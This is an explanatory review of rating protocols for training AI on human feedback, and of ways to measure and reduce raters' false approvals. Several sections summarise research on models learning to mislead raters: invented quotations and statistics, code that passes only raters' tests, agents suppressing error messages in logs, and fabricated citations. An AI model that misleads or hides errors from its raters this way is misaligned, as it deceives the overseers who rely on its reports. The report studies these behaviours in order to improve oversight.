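# Rating protocols that check an AI system's justifications before rewarding them

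## How a rater's approval becomes a reward

Many developers train AI systems on human judgements. A person reads a system's two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. The developer collects thousands of these choices and adjusts the system until it produces more of what people pick. The answers often come with a justification, which is the reasons, evidence or citations the system gives for them. A justification can be convincing but wrong, and a person who does not check it may well pick the answer it supports.

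The people who make these choices are called raters, though some projects use a second AI model as the rater. A rating protocol is the set of rules, information, tools, time and pay that raters work under. It can let raters decide whether to check anything, or it can require them to check the claims that matter before any verdict counts. Required checks should keep some wrong answers from winning approval, but they take time and so lower throughput, the number of ratings a rater completes in an hour. Whether they are worth the lost throughput depends on what happens to a rating after it is submitted.

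### From a choice to a score

The standard method for turning a rater's approval into a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, divides it into three stages. First, developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on answers written by people, so that it follows instructions. Second, they have the model produce several answers to each prompt, show raters two at a time, and record which one the rater prefers as a preference label. They use these labels to fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts raters' judgements and gives any answer a numerical score. Third, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't read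 these new answers, because having people judge every one would cost too much.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model named Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the reader should verify this with recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not show whether the rater knew the fact, looked it up or simply liked the fuller reply. Lambert adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. A pair can go into training even if both answers are wrong.

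To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, the probability that a rater prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about a long document. Answer A is right and has a short, plain argument. Answer B is wrong, but its argument is fluent and quotes a made-up statistic. None of the raters opens the document, and 70 pick B. The best fit is r(B) − r(A) = ln(70/30), or about 0.85, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. If the same raters open the document and only 10 still pick B, the difference becomes ln(10/90), or about −2.2. No particular reward value marks an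 answer as true, because the formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, and adding 5 to both would change neither result.

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. The reward model scores new answers by the features they share with answers that raters have already compared. If raters repeatedly prefer fluent arguments that include statistics, fluency and statistics raise the scores of answers to questions that no rater has seen.

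The last stage enlarges the mistake. The training algorithm maximises

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt this has an exact solution: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ). Say the starting model gives A and B equally often. With τ = 1, the trained model gives the wrong answer 70% of the time, just as often as raters preferred it. With τ = 0.5 the share is 84%, and with τ = 0.25 it is 97%. A modest majority among hurried raters has become near-certainty in the model. A stronger penalty slows the movement without changing its direction.

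Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, meaning that a system scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats invented references as an unusually clear example. An answer can look sourced when it isn't, and nobody can tell without checking the references. Checking takes a lot of work, and the usual process for collecting preference labels leaves it out.

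### Confident wording and missed errors

The 70 raters in the example above are invented, but there is evidence that real raters lean the same way. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts (summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them by language models). Other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the scores on the errors, a refusal to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt contained lowered it much less. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a standard agreement measure), which is unsurprising, since factual errors are harder to spot.

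In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They then annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive text and fewer in cautious text. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Rated assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Assertiveness may raise scores, but better answers may also come across as more assertive.

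The researchers concede that their own annotations are not an unbiased standard. Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is also weak, because it comes from comparing Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command models. Llama 2 sounded more assertive at equal rated quality, but the models differ in many other ways. The finding about raters is better supported, and it shows a weakness that a training algorithm could exploit.

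### Wen and colleagues' experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately raters judged a model's outputs before and after such training. They chose two tasks with a gold label, the best available verdict on an output. The first, QuALITY, is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). They cut each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and had the model choose one and argue for it. The gold label came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. The second, APPS, is a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

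The models were Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. For reading, Wen and colleagues ran the training twice, once with a "task-specific" reward model trained on human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and once with a "general" one trained on data from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This substitute had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

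The human study took about 150 hours. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork judged the reading answers, and most of them described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired more raters, but dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, cheated or worked carelessly while being trained for the study. They sampled 250 questions for each task. Raters had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes for a program, during which they could write test cases and run the code. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after its training. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a program, they earned between $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence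 and $1 for a wrong one.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right. Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate, as many others do, and computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. The false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that raters mark as wrong.

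Laziness does not explain the result either. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people did not produce the averages. On the reading task, more raters also endorsed wrong answers with full confidence.

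The raters' written reasons and the model's outputs suggest how this happened. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and raters noticed. The trained model supported a wrong answer about the finances of open-access publishing with invented quotations full of figures, and the rater cited those figures as the reason for agreeing. It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong option, which can mislead even a rater who looks them up. It defended one option throughout, whereas the untrained model sometimes started by defending one and ended by defending the other.

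On programming tasks, the trained model's incorrect programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, but it passed the rater's first test while the other program failed. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied on running tests instead, which training had rewarded the model for passing.

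Raters in this study did check. They had the passage or a working interpreter, and a financial stake in the verdict. But they lacked time, and training had already prepared the model for the checks they could make. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for gold answers instead, false approvals rose much less.

The study has obvious limits, several of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers only two tasks and two 7-billion-parameter models, which were small for 2024 and are much smaller by current standards. All the raters had similar skills and the same three-minute limit, so the experiment cannot show how much extra time or greater skill would have helped.

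### A dispute over the set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later raised a more serious objection. They had set out to extend the experiment and found problems in its code. On the reading task, the program cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the story. Because neither the model nor the reward models could identify the right answer, training could improve little except the persuasiveness of the arguments. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

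They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer model, Llama 3.1, that reasoned step by step before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. When they cut the stories short for Llama 3.1 again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

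Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that truncation is common in popular training software and a real problem for firms without the computing power for long texts. They said they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The critics answer that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its set-up as ordinary practice.

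The critics seem right on that point, and quoting the jump from 41.0% to 65.1% as an estimate of what a competently run training pipeline does to raters overstates the case. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three settings. They found milder truncation in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and would be surprised if it explained most of the effect there. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. It still holds that a model trained against a judge without the evidence became better at convincing people who had the evidence and three minutes to use it. This result is narrower, but arguably more useful for designing rating protocols. The repaired experiment supports it, since accuracy improved once both the model and its judge had the story, but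 does not separate how much each of them contributed.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why the evidence a rater sees matters so much. In its model, an AI agent acts and the rater sees an observation of what it did, such as a log file, which may leave things out. The rater forms a belief about what happened and compares two observations by the value expected under that belief. The rater's choices still follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with expected value in place of true value. With enough labels, training then finds the behaviour whose observations look best to the rater, which is also the best behaviour when observations leave nothing out.

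In the running example, an agent tries to install a graphics driver and the programming toolkit CUDA, but CUDA fails to install. The agent can leave the error message in the log or add a short command that suppresses it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have hidden a failure or may never have attempted the installation. If the rater thinks concealment is unlikely enough, the rater scores that log above one showing the error, and training teaches the agent to hide errors.

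Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the best available behaviour, the agent's behaviour looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates its value by more. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating its behaviour. In their example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default, so a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped the work. The agent then learns to print a long, detailed log that the rater would have preferred not to read.

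There is a proof that if training on partial observations leads away from the behaviour with the highest true value, the result must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Apparent value equals true value plus the rater's average overestimate minus the rater's average underestimate. The trained behaviour has higher apparent value and lower true value than the best behaviour, so either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. Deceptive inflation is growth in the overestimate, and overjustification is a smaller underestimate achieved by giving up true value. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference labels without a separate reward model.

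The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation and that raters choose by a simple formula, which real people do not. Lang and colleagues consider that assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. Their experiments use toy problems and simulated raters. The theory still implies that telling raters to be more suspicious, without showing them more, can replace hidden errors with padded justifications. It also implies that more labels do not always help. Lang and colleagues tried correcting for what the rater could not see, generously assuming that the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly, and this produced the best behaviour in three of four test cases. In the fourth, the rater saw the same log whether the installation was clean or had its error messages suppressed, so no number of comparisons between these logs could show that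 the rater would value the two installations differently.

The readers in Wen and colleagues' study were in a similar position. They could see the whole passage on the screen, but three minutes was too little time for anyone to read 5,000 tokens carefully.

### What a protocol can change

A label becomes a verified label when the rater gives it only after checking the claims that matter against something outside the answer. Verification is expensive in a market that is already expensive. Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at around $500,000, and on a fixed budget a protocol that doubles the time per rating halves the number of labels. The designer of a protocol can vary:

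- the information in front of the rater, such as the source document, the full log or the correct answer;
- the time allowed for each verdict;
- the tools at hand, from a search engine or a code interpreter to another AI system that looks for errors;
- the instructions, which may ask for one overall preference or for a separate verdict on each claim;
- the people, including their expertise, their training and what they earn for being right;
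- the use of the labels afterwards: whether a verified label counts for more than an unverified one, and whether the reward attaches to the answer, to its justification or to both.

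## Measuring false approvals and the cost of avoiding them

A developer can run a small experiment to find out whether a change to the protocol is worth paying for on a full contract. Two groups of raters judge the same few hundred outputs, one under a protocol that requires checking and the other under a cheaper one that doesn't. The developer already knows which outputs are right, so it can measure each group's false approval rate and false rejection rate, along with its throughput.

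### Building the gold set

The outputs with known verdicts form the gold set. Their labels have to come from a more accurate process than either protocol being tested, such as review by experts without a time limit or a full suite of program tests. Otherwise a careful rater is marked wrong for spotting an error that the labeling process missed.

Even good answer keys contain errors, and a handful can distort the result. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 AI models to review short modules of hardware code, each with a specification. A module counted as buggy if it failed its tests in a simulator. On closer inspection, 6 of the 120 supposedly buggy modules did the same thing as the correct versions and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs that the models had apparently missed. It therefore makes sense to re-examine every item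 on which many raters disagree with the gold label. The person re-examining them should see the disputes from both groups without knowing which group raised each one, because correcting only the labels that the checking group disputes would bias the result in its favour.

Right and wrong justifications should also be equally fluent. If the wrong ones are clumsier, raters can reject them on style, and the cheap protocol will look better than it is. Mahmud partly addressed this by pairing a correct and a buggy module for each specification, showing reviewers one module at a time and removing comments that revealed the answer. But the correct modules were reference solutions, while most of the buggy ones were failed attempts by code-writing models, so reviewers could still have used style as a clue. For justifications, it is safer to sample one model's answers to the same question until a right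 answer and a wrong answer are similar in length and polish. A right answer can still come with an invented source, so each output needs separate gold labels for the answer and the justification.

### Running the comparison

Every item goes through both protocols, but with different raters, since someone who has already looked up a claim will remember it. The developer should assign raters at random and not tell them which model wrote an output.

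The measured time has to cover the whole job, including finding and opening sources. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI-written financial brief. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, and so looks better if only throughput is measured.

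The false approval rate can be just as misleading on its own. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 0.9% and rejected 5.3%. The two models look almost equally good if a test report gives only missed bugs, so it needs to include false rejections and throughput as well.

Raters should also state what is wrong with an output they reject. A rater who rejects nearly everything will reject most wrong answers, sometimes for faults that don't exist. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but identified the real defect in only 41% of them.

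A few hundred items are enough to detect a large difference. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false approvals from 40% to 25% needs about 150 ratings of wrong outputs under each protocol, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The number goes up if a few raters supply most of the ratings, because one person's ratings tend to err in the same direction. In Lijo's simulation with 16 workers, intervals that treated every task as independent contained the true value 88% of the time, rather than the intended 95%.

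### How many approved answers are wrong

The false approval rate is a share of wrong outputs. A developer about to train on the approved ones needs to know how many of *those* are wrong. Let p be the share of all outputs that are right, f the false approval rate, and t the approval rate for right outputs. Then (1−p)f of all outputs are wrong and approved, and pt are right and approved, so

share of approved outputs that are wrong = (1−p)f / ((1−p)f + pt)

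In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training against the task-specific reward raised the false approval rate f from 0.41 to 0.651. Assuming p = 0.5 and t = 0.8, the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 0.205 / (0.205 + 0.4), or 34%, before training to 0.3255 / (0.3255 + 0.4), or 45%, after training.

Among approved outputs, the ratio of wrong to right is (1−p)/p times f/t, so a protocol improves the approved set only if it lowers f proportionally more than t. Suppose raters become more suspicious of all outputs, and f falls from 0.41 to 0.25 while t falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The share of approved outputs that are wrong then falls only from 34% to 33%, and the developer loses three-eighths of the right answers that raters used to approve.

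The formula applies when raters judge each answer right or wrong. If they compare two answers instead, the developer can take the pairs in which only one answer is right and count how often raters prefer the wrong one.

### The price of an avoided false approval

Let c be the number of ratings per hour under the cheap protocol and v the number under the verifying one. Verification adds 1/v − 1/c hours to each rating. If f_c and f_v are the two false approval rates, it also prevents (1−p)(f_c − f_v) false approvals per rating. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

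extra rater-hours per false approval avoided = (1/v − 1/c) / ((1−p)(f_c − f_v))

Suppose raters complete 25 ratings an hour without checking justifications and 14 an hour when they check them. Suppose also that the false approval rates are 0.40 without checks and 0.25 with them, and that half the outputs are wrong. Each rating takes 2.4 minutes without checks and about 4.3 with them. The extra 1.9 minutes prevent an average of 0.075 false approvals, so avoiding one takes about 25 minutes of a rater's time. These inputs are only illustrative, and a real calculation needs rating speeds measured on the task in question, as researchers have done for fact-checking.

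The result is also imprecise. With 150 wrong outputs rated under each protocol, a measured fall of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 4.5 to 25.5 points. The time needed to avoid one false approval could be anywhere from 15 to 83 minutes, even if the throughputs were known exactly. A developer should report that range along with the estimate.

Lijo uses nearly the same ratio to judge whether AI assistance saves time, and calls it the break-even defect cost. The ratio comes from health economics, where the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra health it brings is called the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. A slower process with fewer errors saves time overall if dealing with an error takes longer than the ratio. Lijo calculates it for an older experiment in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those without GPT-4 were right 84.5% of the time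 and took 37.7 minutes on average, while those who had it, plus an overview of how to prompt it, were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right.

In the illustrative case, verification is worthwhile if a false approval does more than 25 minutes' worth of damage. The damage from a wrong training label is hard to estimate, because the reward model can repeat the mistake on answers that no rater sees. The formula also leaves out false rejections. If the verifying protocol rejects many more correct answers than the quicker one, the 25-minute threshold is too low.

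### When wrong answers are rare

If f is measured on a gold set in which half the items are wrong, it may not hold at the real p, because people tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. With p = 0.9 and everything else unchanged, including f, the time spent per false approval avoided rises from 25 minutes to about two hours.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical scans and simulated baggage. When targets appeared in 30% of trials or fewer, observers required much more evidence before reporting one than when targets appeared in about half. Their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. The increase in required evidence was larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. Effects were more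 extreme in smaller studies, so the average effect is probably somewhat inflated.

The make-up of a gold set can cause the same shift. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous cells, which appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images they saw were gold items, which came with feedback. When 20% of the gold items were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When half were cancerous, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the unlabelled images were no different.

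Participants in these studies weren't reading arguments, so applying the results to justifications takes some guesswork. The results do suggest that a gold set in which half the items are wrong, particularly one with feedback, could make raters look more vigilant than they will be in production. It is safer to match the real proportion of wrong outputs and give raters no feedback during the test. This makes the test more expensive, since a developer whose model is right 90% of the time needs 1,500 items to include 150 wrong ones.

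Raters' beliefs about the error rate may also matter. Lijo had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check 40 financial briefs, of which 30% contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true rate, no error got through. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This is weak evidence about people because it comes from one model with explicit costs in its prompt. Still, anything a developer tells raters about the system's record should be the same in the test as in production.

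### Planted errors

Planting errors in correct outputs is a cheaper way to get wrong ones. The developer then knows exactly what is wrong and can choose the type and size of each error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that uses four copies of each scientific paper, one clean and three with four planted errors each. The errors cover mathematics, numbers, citations and general issues, at three levels from subtle to blatant. The clean copy is used to count false alarms, and spreading the 12 errors over three copies keeps each copy closer to a real paper.

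Such a test measures how many planted errors a reviewer catches, and natural errors can be harder to catch. Mahmud used 42 hardware designs with both a real bug and a planted one. Across the 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. This is probably because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own mistake sits in code that the model generated to look right. The same probably applies to justifications. If someone changes one number in a sound argument, the rest may contradict it, but a model defending a wrong answer can make its whole argument consistent.

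The choice of planted errors also affects the results. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors, spread evenly across its error categories. If AI reviewers are worst at catching the kinds of error that are most common in real papers, an even spread makes them look better than they are. The test also did not measure false alarms.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors for human experts to find. EduPanel is an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities by themselves. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, with a warning that it could be wrong, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points, and later threw out 8 of these changes as invalid, which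 left 26. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 on a changed score counted as catching the error.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and gave equally low ratings to 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, the largest the scale allows. If we count every score they did not catch as approved, f is 0.56 and t is 0.90, and with p = 0.5 about 38% of the approved scores would be wrong. This is a little harsh on the experts, because it counts an agreement rating of 3 as approval when a 3 expresses little support for the score.

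These experts missed more than half of the errors even though they had already formed their own view of each video, which many raters have not done. But a score for a teaching video is partly a matter of taste, so the 44% may not apply to factual claims. One researcher also set the reference scores while able to see the AI's comments, although the experts' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores barely changed under four other ways of setting the reference. Experts who noticed an error often left their own scores unchanged, since they revised them for 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct scores. A protocol therefore needs to specify what happens to the label when a rater objects.

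### Why agreement is not enough

Developers often report how much raters agree with one another because this requires no gold labels, but raters can agree and all be wrong. One video in Dong and colleagues' study placed DNA replication in prophase I, the first stage of meiosis, although it happens earlier, in interphase. All 12 experts, scoring alone, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the gold labels.

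Raters can have a high percentage agreement without reading anything. Two raters who each approve 95% of outputs at random will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a case where three AI raters answered "false" for nearly every item in one category. Their percentage agreement was high, but kappa was low because they disagreed about which few items were exceptions. Kappa still can't detect a mistake that all the raters make.

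Raters can also agree more because they were all influenced by the same thing. In a study by Dong and colleagues, agreement among experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 (1 is perfect) after they saw the AI judge's scores. Their accuracy also improved, but their agreement could have risen in the same way if the judge had been wrong.

Taking a majority vote among several raters helps only if each rater is more likely than not to be right. If three raters independently judge a wrong output, and each approves it with probability f, the chance that at least two approve it is f³ + 3f²(1−f). With f = 0.41 this is 0.37, a small improvement. With f = 0.651 it is 0.72, so the vote is worse than a single rater. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in data from an earlier laboratory experiment. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among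 seven people missed even more.

Real raters are rarely independent, so voting usually helps less than the formula suggests. Mahmud asked three AI models for five verdicts on each module, and 93 to 94% of the modules received five identical verdicts. Majority voting did not change accuracy or lowered it slightly.

### Testing again after training

Training can change f, so a result from before training may no longer hold. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, f rose even though only the model had changed. Errors planted beforehand would not have revealed the rise, because they had not been selected for their ability to get past a judge. After each round of training, the developer needs new outputs from the trained model, new gold labels, and raters who have not seen the questions.

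The second test can change which protocol is worth using. Suppose the protocols still produce 25 and 14 ratings an hour, and half the outputs are right. If the faster protocol's false approval rate rises from 0.41 to 0.651 while the verifying protocol's stays at 0.25, the extra rating time needed to avoid each false approval falls from about 24 minutes to about 9. But a model trained on labels from the verifying protocol is also rewarded for errors that pass its checks, so that protocol's false approval rate could also rise. If it rose to 0.60 while the faster protocol's rose to 0.651, avoiding each false approval would take about 74 extra minutes.

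## Checking claims against their cited sources

The most direct way to verify a justification is to open the sources it cites. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) had its question-answering system supply references so that raters could check its answers this way. Judging whether an arbitrary claim is true often takes expertise, even with a search engine, but judging whether a given passage supports the claim is much easier. It is also easier to write clear instructions for, which helps raters agree. But a real source can still be irrelevant or wrong, and raters told only to "check the citations" must each decide which of these problems to look for.

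### The procedure

A full check has five steps:

1. Split the justification into atomic claims, and write each one as a full sentence that makes sense alone. "In a trial of 3,000 patients, the drug cut deaths by a fifth" contains one claim about the size of the trial and another about its result.
2. Confirm that each cited source exists and is the work described.
3. Read the cited passage, with enough of the surrounding text to see what it refers to.
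4. Judge support, meaning whether the passage gives sufficient grounds for the whole claim.
5. Judge whether the source is reliable, and whether it is representative of what other good sources report.

Checking the steps in order saves time because a claim that fails one step needs no further checking. The rater should record which step the claim failed, because a missing source and a weak source warrant different verdicts.

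*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) gives many examples from GopherCite, a DeepMind system built on a 280-billion-parameter language model. GopherCite runs a Google search and backs its answer with a quote from one of the results. One question asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, that is home to a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence from a page about the town, which named its team, the Castleford Tigers. The answer splits into three claims, about the county, the river and the team. All three pass the second step because the page exists and the quote is genuine. Only the claim about the team passes the fourth step, because nothing in the quote places the town in West Yorkshire or on the Aire. Raters marked the answer as unsupported.

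The answer is still correct. A rater who has checked only the quote can report that it doesn't support the answer, but has no grounds for calling the answer false.

Splitting a justification into claims can also hide a fault in its reasoning. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a web page that said so. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible. The quote supports the statement about strawberries, but not the implied claim that it explains where their seeds are. When a justification draws a conclusion from evidence, the rater should list that inference as a separate claim. The rater should also list claims without a citation, because otherwise a system can put its weakest claims in sentences that nobody has to check.

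### Votes from people who need not check

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied which answers people prefer when no protocol makes them check the cited sources. On their public website, visitors asked two anonymous AI systems with web search a question and voted for the better answer. In seven weeks they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes across 13 models.

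The researchers added differences between the two answers' features to the Bradley-Terry formula to see which features were associated with winning. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.21. For about 800 conversations, an automated pipeline split the answers into claims, fetched each cited page and labelled it as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones.

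The researchers normalised these differences, so the coefficients do not give the effect of one extra citation. When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, an answer that leads by one normalised unit wins 57.2% of the time if the lead is in supporting citations and 56.7% if it is in irrelevant ones. A reward model fitted to these votes would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. For some of the irrelevant citations, the page was loosely related to the claim or the claim went slightly beyond the page, and only someone who read the page would notice the mismatch.

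Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may have won because it covered more material. The labels also came from a language model, and if it sometimes confused supporting citations with irrelevant ones, the two estimated coefficients would be closer together than the true ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect in either direction, but in a sample of this size, that is weak evidence that people overlook them.

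Votes look like an even worse guide to a source's reliability. After accounting for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that visitors tended to favour answers citing social media and community blogs and disfavour those citing Wikipedia. They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too old for one about recent events. Those would be reasonable reasons to prefer another answer, but they have little to do with which source is more likely to be right.

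### Sources that do not exist

Some citations fail at the second step because the system invented them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study by Zain Naboulsi, measured how often this happens and what makes it more common. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model.

The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third had well-known sources, a third had real sources that few people cite, and a third had no correct source, so any citation would be invented. The study tested twelve models from three families, ranging from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and three later versions from successive stages of post-training (further training to follow instructions and please raters). Every model answered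 every question under four prompts. One asked only the question, one also requested at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one requested a long answer without mentioning sources.

| | Question only | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

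The percentages are the study's statistical model estimates of how often an answer contained at least one invented source. The two changes differ by 47.8 points, which is the study's main result. Answer length explains only part of the rise in post-trained models. Their rate was about 28 points lower when Naboulsi requested a long answer instead of citations.

The fall in base models means less than it seems to, because they seldom cited anything and mostly stopped citing when asked for citations. Naboulsi later added three models, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which invented sources in 48% of its answers to the plain question and 72% when asked for citations. Across all fifteen models, the change in post-trained models and the change in base models differed by 41.5 points, nearly all of it from the rise in post-trained models.

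Naboulsi also tested what a careless evaluator would reward. He trained a small preference model on four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the authors' names and the journals or courts looked. The model couldn't tell whether the sources existed. On pairs of answers from a model family it had not seen in training, it preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's 86% of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, this fell to 52%, and almost all of those pairs were ties. So the preference came from the number of citations, and convincing names and formatting added almost nothing. The test used no human raters, but votes in Search Arena also tend to favor answers with more citations.

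One of the registered predictions failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if training rewards answers for looking sourced, invention should rise most on questions whose sources are real but obscure, because a model is unlikely to have memorised those sources and making something up would increase its reward the most. The estimated rate of invention on those questions did rise steeply, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in fully trained ones, but it rose about as much on questions with well-known sources. With the first twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

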